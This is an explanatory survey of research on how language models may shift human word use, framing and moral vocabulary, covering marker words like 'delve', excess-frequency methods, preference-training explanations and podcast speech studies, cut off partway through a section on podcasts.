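# Evidence that language model use shifts human vocabulary, framings and opinions

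## What it would mean for language models to change how people speak and think

A language model is a computer system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Hundreds of millions of people now ask language models for facts, advice and help with their writing. Over the same years, linguists have found that certain words, especially "delve", have become far more common in scientific papers and elsewhere. Other researchers have tested whether writing with a language model changes people's opinions.

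Some of these findings concern only style, such as the fashion for "delve", and languages pick up and drop such fashions all the time. It would matter more if language models changed what people jointly mean by moral words such as "fair" or "harm", because people use those words to settle disputes, write laws and blame one another. A recurring question in the research is whether language models change only style or also these shared meanings.

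### Four things that can change

Take the word "fair", and a town that is arguing over a cap on rents.

The simplest change is in how often people use the word "fair". Residents who used to write that a rule was "reasonable" start writing that it is "fair and reasonable", and "fair" appears twice as often in letters to the council. The residents still take the same sides and would still call the same rules fair.

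Framing is the choice of aspects, reasons and tone used to present an issue. Last year, letter writers asked whether the rent cap was fair to tenants facing a rent rise, and this year they ask whether it is fair to people still looking for a flat. The word "fair" appears just as often, and each writer may hold the same opinion as before, but readers will be thinking about a different group of people.

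A belief can change while vocabulary and framing stay the same. A resident learns that landlords elsewhere sold their properties after a similar rent cap, and decides that the cap is unfair after all, though she still means the same thing by "fair".

The meaning of a moral word is what a community applies it to and what follows from applying it. Suppose the town once called an arrangement fair when it gave more to people in greater need, and now calls it fair when the same procedure applies to everybody. Or suppose a charge of unfairness once obliged the council to answer, and now only signals annoyance. In either case, "the cap is unfair" would be a different accusation, even if "fair" appeared in the letters as often as ever and the same people supported the cap for its effect on rents.

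These changes often occur together. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently between logically identical options when the wording presents them as losses instead of gains, so a change of framing can also change decisions. The changes are also easy to mistake for one another. If a survey finds that fewer residents call the rent cap fair, their view of the cap may have changed, or their standard of fairness may have. Telling which requires further questions about cases where no facts have changed, such as the marking of an exam. Someone who has only learned something new about landlords will judge the marking as she did before.

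Word meanings vary more between people than speakers suppose. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a word as an index into a codebook that a community maintains together, while the content sits in each person's head. They cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that others shared their own. The same is presumably true of words such as "fairness". A change in shared meaning would then be a change in how many people hold each variant, and most speakers might not notice it.

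Juzek (2026) notes in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* that existing analyses of AI-associated words examine how common the words are, not what they mean.

### Three ways a word can arrive

Linguists who study these shifts look for marker words, which language models use much more often than people did before 2023. Suppose one such word, "delve", appears in the abstract of a scientific paper. A language model may have written it, if the author asked ChatGPT to polish a draft and pasted in the result. Or the author may have started using "delve" in her own writing after months of reading a chatbot's answers, the way people adopt a friend's turn of phrase. Or she may never have used a chatbot and picked the word up from colleagues.

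If a chatbot put a word in a researcher's abstract and she hasn't adopted it, the next abstract she writes without the chatbot will read like the ones she wrote in 2020. Her own vocabulary has changed only if she keeps using the word without the chatbot, whether she got it from a chatbot or from colleagues. Other people can then pick it up from her. Text that models write still matters because it is part of what people read and can copy.

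Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, describes this using a theory that treats a language as a pool of competing variants from which speakers select. A widely used model changes how often people encounter each variant, but speakers still do the selecting. They can adopt a word, ignore it, or drop it once it starts to sound like AI.

Readers can seldom tell from a written text how a word got into it. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek said that proof would require either an effective detector of AI text or authors who admit to using a chatbot, and he thought neither was dependable. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by studying unscripted podcast conversations, where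 speakers choose their own words, and found that several marker words also became more common there after ChatGPT's release. Researchers still cannot tell from a transcript whether a speaker got a word from a chatbot or from another person.

### Why models have favourite words

Language models use some words, such as "delve", more often than people do. These marker words seem surprising, because a system that learns from human text to predict the next word should use them about as often as people do. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) investigates the cause.

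They first searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron". They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts from summaries of real ones. One was "delves", which had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

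The most obvious explanation was that the words came from the training text. Companies do not publish what they train on, so Juzek and Ward checked likely sources, namely scientific preprints, news text and Wikipedia. The 21 words were far rarer in all of them than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Another popular theory was that the words came from the English of the workers who rate answers for AI companies, usually Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no support for this theory in collections of several national varieties of English, though most of these were only about a million words long.

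To test the role of model architecture, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a model that outsiders can inspect. The versions share an architecture, but only the chat version has had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Juzek and Ward measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a model can predict the text more easily. For the base version, human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites scored almost the same (1.62 and 1.63). For the chat version, ChatGPT's rewrites were more predictable, scoring 0.89 against 1.05 for the human abstracts. The shared architecture cannot explain that difference, so the later training is a more likely cause.

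This does not rule out the other causes. Juzek and Ward found no evidence for them but still suspect that training data and design choices play some part. The entropy gap could also come from features of ChatGPT's prose other than the 21 words.

The later training includes a stage called preference training, in which workers repeatedly compare alternative answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then adjusts the model so that answers like the chosen ones become more likely. If the workers even slightly prefer texts containing "intricate", the model may learn to produce the word more often. Juzek and Ward suggest that rushed workers might well have this preference, because a learned-sounding word is quicker to spot than a good argument. Their first attempt to observe such a preference was inconclusive. Participants from India showed no significant preference for abstracts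 with marker words, and they tended to reject the ones that opened with "delve".

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with better materials. They cut 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of the newer Llama 3.2 continue them, a base version and one with preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the trained version's. The trained version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the human originals. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since AI companies hire many raters there. They asked them to choose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained many of the words that the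 trained version overused. After exclusions, participants chose that abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

That result supports the preference-training account, though the raters' preference is small. Juzek and Ward argue that training amplifies such preferences, but they did not test this by training a model on their ratings, and their two Llama versions also differ in other training. "Nuanced", the word with the largest jump, fits the account poorly. When the richer abstract contained it, raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward guess that the raters already associated the word with ChatGPT.

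OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) partly fills this gap with a case from inside the company. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Engineers traced the habit to a reward signal (a score that steers training) designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The word also spread to answers outside that setting and appeared many times in the training text for a later model. The case links a reward to a word fairly clearly, though the reward was meant to encourage a personality and did not come from the preferences of hurried raters.

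Some of the peculiarity is present before instruction or preference training. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text on 24 features of style. One small base model, OLMo-1B, differed from human usage on 18 of them, and its instruction-trained version differed on 22. Base models also affect how the models built on them treat value words. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, by comparing their scores for one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma scored the answers differently even when they had been trained on the same human preferences. More preference data narrowed the difference, but in some models a gap between words of agency and words of communion (roughly, achieving things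 and getting on with others) remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

These habits depend on training, so they vary between developers. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in essays by twelve models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words and Meta's Llama models used none, while a sample of published human essays averaged 3.2. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports a Mandarin construction that appeared 0.9 times per 10,000 characters in human text and 2.4 to 8.7 times in text from commercial models. Ten of twelve openly released models used it less than 0.5 times. When Juzek ranked the English words that models overuse, the ranking for OpenAI's GPT had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini.

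Developers can also reduce these habits through training. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) reduced a Gemma model's use of a long list of overused words and phrases by about 90%, with hardly any loss in writing quality. OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than the models of 2023. Marker words therefore vary by model and year. A company that can make its model use "delve" less could also try to change how it uses more important words. The strongest version of this fear is conceptual domination, a party's unchecked power to decide which concepts or meanings others must use.

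### Before-and-after counts, experiments and effect sizes

A before-and-after comparison measures the same thing on either side of an event, here the release of ChatGPT. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 news articles contained a certain word in 2021 and 15 did in 2024. If the word had already been gaining 10% a year, that trend alone would have brought it to about 13.3 by 2024, leaving about 1.7 to be explained by something new. Researchers call this remainder the excess frequency. Correcting for the earlier trend matters because almost all of Juzek and Ward's 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed.

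Juzek tracked the 20 words that GPT overused most in each of 34 languages and found that they became 15.1% more common on average in news text between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Comparison words, which GPT and people had used equally often, became 4.5% rarer, which makes a general drift of vocabulary a less likely explanation. Other causes remain possible, such as a change in which news sites the collection drew on, and Juzek calls the finding correlational.

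In a randomized experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" or "cup". Later, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Prior preference cannot explain the gap, because assigning the synonyms at random made the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits the researchers did not measure. The setting was narrow, with one session and a three-minute break. Each pair of words also referred to the same object, so the result applies to word choice and not to meaning.

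Experiments on opinions often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. For example, people who wrote about the rent cap with a slanted writing assistant might rate the cap 4.6 on a seven-point scale, while people who wrote alone rate it 4.0. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, d = (4.6 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.4. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a random member of the assistant group will rate the cap higher than a random member of the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the same difference would give a d of 0.2. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't account for how many people an effect reaches or how long it lasts.

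## Word counts in papers, reviews and websites

Most of the evidence that writing has changed since ChatGPT comes from scientific papers, which are dated, are held in databases by the million, and used to change slowly in style. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) set out a method that several later studies use or adapt. They modelled it on studies of excess mortality, which compare the number of deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years.

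Earlier studies mostly compared papers with samples of human and machine text, as Liang and colleagues did in 2024 to estimate the number of peer reviews that language models had altered. The results depended on guesses about which models scientists used and what they asked the models to do. Without using such samples, Kobak and colleagues searched 15.1 million English PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that had suddenly become more common.

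### Calculating excess frequency

For each word and each year, Kobak and colleagues counted the share of abstracts that contained the word at least once. Call the share in 2024 *p*. They then estimated *q*, the share that would have contained the word in 2024 if its earlier trend had continued. To get *q*, they took the share in 2022 and added the rise from 2021 to 2022 twice, once for each of the two following years:

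*q* = *p*(2022) + 2 × [*p*(2022) − *p*(2021)]

If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they treated the change as zero, so *q* is never lower than the 2022 share. This makes the method less likely to overestimate the excess. They left 2023 out of the trend because ChatGPT could already have affected that year's abstracts.

Two numbers then describe the excess. The gap, *p* − *q*, is how many more abstracts contain the word than the trend predicts. The ratio, *p*/*q*, is how many times more common the word is than predicted. Rare words can have huge ratios but tiny gaps, while common words can have large gaps but ratios close to 1.

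"Delves" had a ratio of 28.0. As an example with invented figures, suppose 4 in every 100,000 abstracts contained "delves" in 2021 and 5 did in 2022. The trend adds 1 a year, so *q* for 2024 is 7 per 100,000, and a ratio of 28 puts *p* at 196 per 100,000. The gap is 189 per 100,000, or about 0.19 percentage points. Even with a ratio that high, only about one abstract in 500 would contain the word.

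"Potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 34% of abstracts contained it in 2021 and 35% in 2022. Then *q* is 37%, *p* is 42.2%, and the ratio is only 1.14. Few readers would notice such a change, but PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so the gap amounts to some 78,000 additional abstracts containing "potential".

### From a gap to a share of abstracts

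A gap gives a minimum estimate of the share of abstracts that language models processed. If nothing else made "potential" more common in 2024, models must have processed the additional abstracts that contained the word. The gap is 5.2 points, so on that assumption models processed at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because models also polish abstracts without adding "potential", or polish ones that already contained it.

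A set of words catches more of these abstracts than any single word does. Adding up the gaps for single words would count some abstracts several times, so Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set and projected that share forward in the same way. They used two sets with no words in common. A set of 291 rarer style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial", "insights" and "within", gave a gap of 13.4 points. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year. They had chosen both sets to make the gap large, which risks including some words that rose for other reasons, but the close agreement between such different sets is reassuring.

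The minimum varied by country, journal and field. It was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia, and about 20% for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, 25% for the journal *Sensors*, and 41% for computational papers from China.

These differences don't necessarily reflect how often authors use models. Native English speakers may use models just as much but be better at spotting and deleting words that sound unnatural. Prestigious journals also take longer to publish, so fewer of their 2024 papers were written after ChatGPT's release. Kobak and colleagues suspect that the true share across biomedicine is closer to the highest minimum estimates, above 30%, which would fit what researchers report in surveys.

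### Covid changed the nouns

Scientific vocabulary also changes in response to world events. "Ebola" was 9.9 times as common as predicted in 2015, and "zika" 40.4 times in 2017. During the Covid pandemic, words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" reached more than 1,000 times their predicted frequency, with gaps of up to 6 percentage points between actual and predicted frequency. If "delves" had become more common for similar reasons, its rise would be weak evidence of language models' influence.

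Kobak and colleagues therefore ran the same calculation for every year from 2013. They found 190 words with a marked excess in 2021, the highest figure of the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. They sorted all 900 words that had shown an excess in any year into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without looking at which year each word came from. The excess words from the pandemic were almost all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", and content words were mostly nouns. In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words, of which 66% were verbs and 14% were adjectives.

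In 2021, researchers used new words because they had a new subject. Authors in many unrelated fields began to write "underscores" and "showcasing" within the same two years. A shared writing tool explains this change and a new subject does not, especially since language models are known to overuse these words.

In 2021, the share of abstracts with at least one of four Covid words was 6.9 percentage points above its trend, about half the gap for style words in 2024.

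### Where the counts stand in 2026

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They tracked 14,484 lemmas, or dictionary forms, so that "delves" and "delving" both count as "delve", and tested whether each one's trend changed after 2022. They found that 796 lemmas surged, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then dropped. Computer science changed the most and mathematics the least.

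They call the number of affected words "negligibly small" compared with the tens of millions of distinct words in their papers. This comparison makes the vocabulary look more stable than it is, because most of those millions must be names, codes and other rare strings. About 7% of the lemmas they tested changed. Their broader measures do support stability. The variety of words within a passage showed no significant break in any of the five disciplines, and the use of scientific terms kept rising much as it had before. But they had only three yearly values after 2022, so their tests could easily miss a modest change.

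The affected words also keep changing. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched for 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from MDPI, a large open-access publisher. Most of the terms rose sharply until 2024, but 30 became less common in 2025. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found a similar split in 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. The table shows how the use of two words changed. The MDPI figures are the share of articles that contain the word, and the CHI figures are uses per 10,000 words.

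| Word | Source | 2022 | 2024 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | Thelwall and Kousha (MDPI) | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% (2025) |
| "underscore" | Thelwall and Kousha (MDPI) | 0.7% | 11.7% | 21.0% (2025) |
| "delve" | Kosch and colleagues (CHI) | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 (2026) |
| "underscore" | Kosch and colleagues (CHI) | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 (2026) |

One reason "delve" has become less common is that newer models have stopped using it, along with "intricate", as *Beyond Via* (2026) reports. Authors have also learned which words suggest that they used a model. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of 1.8 million articles, cites Geng and Trotta's finding that "delve" and other publicised words fell in preprint abstracts soon after the publicity, while less well-known marker words kept rising. Geng and Trotta attribute this to authors adapting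 how they use the tools. In the engineering abstracts, marker words were on average 81.8% more common than projected between March 2023 and December 2025, though they too declined during 2025.

A decline in marker words does not mean that authors use models less. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) adapts the method of Kobak and colleagues but reselects the marker words each year. Its estimate of the share of abstracts that models influenced rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025. A fixed list would have become less useful over the same period. At CHI, 11 of 17 published marker words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their earlier level in 2026.

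Some changes go beyond the frequency of particular words. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examined four collections of preprint abstracts and found longer words, lower readability scores and flatter sentence structure after 2022. These changes were strongest in papers related to AI but also appeared in other fields, and removing words such as "delve" would not undo them. But they are harder to attribute to language models, because academic prose was already becoming denser. In papers from the CHI conference, the share of long words began to rise in 2021, but the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT appeared in 2024. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up a change that was already under way.

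### Question-and-answer sites and news

Websites are harder to study this way than journals. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers from 2019 to 2024 on 170 sites of Stack Exchange, a network where volunteers answer questions on topics from programming to parenting. He tried to identify excess words from the answers themselves, as Kobak and colleagues had done with abstracts, but changes in topic obscured changes in style, and his lists included "children", "marriage", "oxygen" and "egypt". The method works on PubMed because the database is enormous and its topics change slowly.

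Liu's main analysis used 56 marker words from earlier studies, which he chose before reading any of the answers. These words rose about 14% above their earlier trend. To check that this was not a general drift, he made 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been about as common. The list that increased most rose by about 7%. "Delve" did not rise. "Ensure" contributed a lot to the increase, but the marker list still rose by 10% without it.

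The rise varied widely between sites. Liu ranked the sites by how often people had edited answers within 30 days of posting, using answers from before ChatGPT's release. The marker words rose by about 29% relative to ordinary words on the least edited third of sites and did not change on the most edited third.

Liu found the same pattern among answers that nobody had ever edited, which suggests that it did not arise from editors removing the marker words. The pattern also followed how often authors edited their own answers, and edits by other people added little to it. People who habitually revise their answers may have less use for generated text. The least edited sites are also mostly small support forums for particular products and technologies, where a chatbot's answer may be more useful or more welcome. Liu had no data on who used a model, so he could not choose between these explanations.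 He also had not planned the comparison, and editing came out as the strongest predictor among 15 traits, so the result needs repeating on other platforms.

Juzek found a similarly uneven rise in marker words in news text across 34 languages. To identify each language's marker words, he cut up to 100,000 news sentences in half, had a version of GPT-4.1 complete them, and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, so the model overuses similar words even in unrelated languages.

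The top 20 words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. They rose by 88.9% in Romanian, 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, and fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese. The fall in Persian is more likely to come from differences in which news sites the collection drew on each year, which Juzek could not check, than from chatbots. Such differences could also explain part of the rise in Romanian, so the average across languages is more informative than the figure for any one language. That average is 15.1% for the top 20 words in each language and 9.9% for the top 50. Even the English rise is much smaller than those in scientific papers. Juzek suggests this is because journalists are usually highly proficient in the language they publish in, and so need less help from a model.

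### Model use or changed habits

Word counts are good evidence that many authors use language models. The words that models overuse became more common in many fields at once after ChatGPT's release. The increase also occurred in papers that weren't about AI. At CHI in 2024, "delve" appeared 0.59 times per 10,000 words in papers that never mentioned language models, compared with 0.76 times in papers that did.

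Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, tested the link to models more directly. They compared about 20,000 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to 2024, and found that 13% of the shared vocabulary had changed significantly in frequency. Some of these changes, such as the rise of "prompt", reflected a change of topic. They then asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages from the older papers, which kept the topic fixed, so any difference had to come from the model. Of the words that had risen or fallen most in the real papers, GPT-3.5 added or removed many of the everyday words but almost none of the technical terms.

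The counts describe large collections and cannot show whether a model wrote a particular text. In the engineering study, 33% of abstracts contained at least one marker word before ChatGPT's release, and 54.4% did afterwards. Treating a marker word as proof of model use would therefore wrongly implicate many authors.

Word counts also cannot distinguish text that a model wrote from a change in someone's own writing habits. The minimum of 13.5% assumes that the additional marker words came from models. If enough authors have adopted these words themselves, the true share of abstracts processed with a model could be lower. Authors who use a model and then delete the marker words cause the opposite error. Their papers add nothing to the excess of marker words, so the minimum remains valid but is less informative.

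Kobak and colleagues expect people's adoption of models' words to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct use of models. The history of "delve" fits that expectation. If thousands of researchers had adopted the word, it should have stayed common after models stopped favouring it, but at CHI it was back to its 2022 level by 2026. Researchers may, however, have adopted "delve" and then dropped it once it became embarrassing. Either model use or adoption could explain the continuing rise of "underscore".

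Following the same people over time does not show how marker words got into their writing if researchers see only what they publish. Liu studied 9,573 people who regularly answered questions both before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of their answers with a marker word rose more on sites with more programming questions, so newcomers cannot explain the whole change. But Liu could not tell whether these regulars had pasted a model's text, revised it, or picked up the words from reading.

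### Moral words in the lists

The lists of marker words contain almost no moral terms. Thelwall and Kousha's 80 terms are nearly all words of emphasis and energy, such as "crucial", "robust" and "leverage". The closest to a moral term is "commendable", which appeared in 0.1% of articles in 2021, 1.4% in 2024 and 0.6% in 2025. Kobak and colleagues single out no moral terms.

Models seem to be replacing plain words with longer ones, whatever the subject. The first five words on Bekkerman and colleagues' list of declining words are "good", "show", "happen", "bigger" and "kind". Scientists mostly use "good" to describe things like a fit or a yield, so its decline probably doesn't reflect a retreat from moral judgement.

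The words found in news text are a little closer to moral vocabulary, though still very different from the words people use to accuse one another of wrongdoing. GPT-4.1 used the French word "impartialité" in 24 of its endings, while the human writers never used it. In English news, "dedication" became 62.3% more common between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, and "resilience" became 23.3% more common. These words name qualities that people admire, and a model that often uses them may make news stories more approving.

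The lists therefore provide no evidence that language models have changed how often people use words like "fair", "harm" or "rights". They are also poorly suited to finding such a change. Most come from scientific papers, where arguments about right and wrong are rare. Researchers also prefer marker words that are unrelated to a paper's subject, and moral words are often related to it. If "harm" became more common in medical abstracts, the most likely reason would be more research on side effects, and a careful researcher would leave the word off the list. Word counts also cannot show whether a word's meaning has changed.

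Miletić and Falk looked beyond word frequency to the contexts in which words appear. They used word embeddings, which represent a word by the words that tend to occur near it, to compare papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. In the later papers, "ensure" appeared in a narrower range of contexts and more often meant guaranteeing the quality of something, such as a dataset. "Utilize" appeared in a wider range of contexts and more often just meant "use", whereas earlier it had often meant using something to the fullest. These shifts were partial. In the group of examples illustrating the newer sense of "ensure", 57% came from the later papers and the rest from the earlier ones.

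This shows that a word's typical use can shift within a few years while language models are spreading, at least for ordinary verbs in one technical field. Researchers could make the same comparison for "fair" or "harm", but they would need texts in which people argue about what is fair, because in papers on language technology "fairness" is often a technical property of a model.

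## Word counts in recorded speech

Unscripted speech shows better than text whether people themselves have changed, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation.

However, much recorded speech is scripted. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words such as "significant" had become more common in both the abstracts of machine-learning papers and about 1,000 conference presentations. A speaker who asks ChatGPT to draft a presentation may read its words aloud. Political speeches have the same limitation as evidence. *how does congressmember use ai*, a LessWrong forum post, tracks a rise in marker words over ten years of speeches in the US Congress, but its author accepts that the rise does not prove that anyone used AI. Politicians do use AI for other texts. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency*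 reports that researchers found AI-assisted passages in 243 of about 4,200 proposals submitted to the Westminster parliament, and no politician had disclosed them.

### Finding unscripted talk

The largest study of speech is by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, Yakura recalls that about a year after ChatGPT's release, he noticed himself using "delve" more. He and his colleagues found the same change in 360,445 academic talks on the YouTube channels of research institutions. Because academics often prepare their talks, the team also collected 771,591 podcast episodes, which they replaced in 2026 with a larger collection covering January 2017 to April 2026.

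To keep only real conversation, the researchers took a ten-minute slice from the middle of each episode and required at least two speakers and four exchanges. This removed most religious podcasts, which usually have a single speaker, and the team dropped the rest of that category. Two people can also read from a script, so three assistants listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded. They treated about five hesitations, repetitions, self-corrections or fillers such as "um" in 30 seconds as a sign of unscripted speech. The researchers then trained a classifier on the ratings, and it was about 90% accurate on episodes not used in training. Filtering with the classifier left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

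They also transcribed every episode with the same software. YouTube's own transcripts showed an odd jump in "um" around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription system.

### Building a synthetic "delve"

To identify words typical of ChatGPT without relying on the podcast data, Yakura and colleagues had three OpenAI models polish, improve or rephrase about 18,000 scientific abstracts, nearly all from before ChatGPT. A word's GPT score is the logarithm of the ratio between the odds that an edited abstract contains it and the odds that an original does. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, meaning its odds were more than 50 times as high in the edited abstracts.

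Yakura's team then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release. For scientific abstracts, Kobak and colleagues instead extended the earlier trend in a straight line.

They first discarded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". Scientific American describes the controls as synonyms such as "examine" and "explore", but the current analysis avoids close synonyms for a good reason. If people say "delve" where they used to say "explore", then "explore" becomes rarer, and a comparison between the two words exaggerates the rise of "delve". The team also discarded words that ChatGPT clearly favours or avoids. From the rest they took the 100 words whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" before the release, and a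 computer chose the weights that gave the closest match:

synthetic "delve" = 0.236 × "arc" + 0.198 × "dose" + 0.161 × "convey" + 0.121 × "trauma" + 0.107 × "Mars" + …

Each word here stands for the logarithm of the share of episodes that contained it in a given month. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. The words are unrelated in meaning to "delve". The method only requires that their use rose and fell with that of "delve" for years and that ChatGPT did not change how often they were used.

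The same mix of words gives the expected frequency of "delve" after November 2022. If the expected frequency is 100 in every 10,000 episodes, and the word appears in 144, then "delve" is 44% above its synthetic control.

### What p = 0.010 means

A gap like this could open by chance, since no mix of words will track "delve" perfectly forever, so Yakura and colleagues ran a placebo test. They took each of the 100 comparison words in turn, treated it as the word ChatGPT favoured, and built a synthetic control for it from the others. For every word, they then compared the size of the gaps between the word and its control before and after the release.

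In science and technology podcasts, the synthetic "delve" typically differed from the real monthly figure by about 13% before the release and about 29% afterwards. The test uses squared differences on a logarithmic scale, which were 4.2 times as large after the release as before it. None of the 100 comparison words had a ratio that high.

If ChatGPT's release had made no difference to "delve", the word would be one of 101 similar words, each equally likely to come first, so its chance of coming first would be 1/101, or about 0.010. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. It is neither the probability that ChatGPT had no effect nor a measure of the effect's size. With 100 comparison words, 0.010 is also the lowest p-value the test can give, so the result would be the same whether "delve" came first by a small margin or a large one.

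"Delve" always ranks near the top, but the result depends somewhat on how the researchers pick and weight the comparison words. When they kept the synonyms and the words that ChatGPT favours in the pool, p rose to 0.050, meaning four of the 100 comparison words did at least as well as "delve". With a simpler weighting method, three did.

### Which words rose, and for how long

The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its synthetic control in each kind of podcast. The first period is 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the second is the last six months of the data. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

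| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

Only the science and technology figure for the first period is clearly above zero. The business figure just passes the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.040) and the education figure just misses it (p = 0.059). The sample of all categories, which comes closest to podcasts in general, is compatible with no rise. This pattern makes sense if the word spread from people who read a lot of ChatGPT's prose, but it also means the evidence comes mainly from one group of speakers.

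Yakura and colleagues then looked at 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts, focusing on the 36 with the highest GPT scores. None of the 36 is a term of moral judgement. After the release, 28 of them rose in frequency relative to their synthetic controls and eight fell. The change was statistically credible for 13 of the words that rose, including "showcase", "boast", "meticulous" and "intricacies", and for two of those that fell.

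On average, use of the 36 words rose about 7% a year, or roughly 11% over the 18 months after the release. The median peak was about 50% above the synthetic control, but a peak is a word's highest point and is a poor guide to a typical month. Words that ChatGPT underuses did not become rarer.

"Underscore" was one of the two words that credibly fell, although it has risen enormously in scientific papers. If scientists had picked up the word from ChatGPT and now used it on their own, it should have become more common in science podcasts too. Its fall there suggests that much of the rise in papers comes from model-written text, though "underscore" may also just be too bookish for conversation.

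### A closer look at 17 podcasts

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied far less speech but chose it by hand. They picked 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology that are popular in the United States, such as *Lex Fridman* and *Radiolab*, and listened to a sample episode of each to check that people were talking freely. They took 1,326 episodes, half from before 2022 and half from after it, containing 22.1 million words in total.

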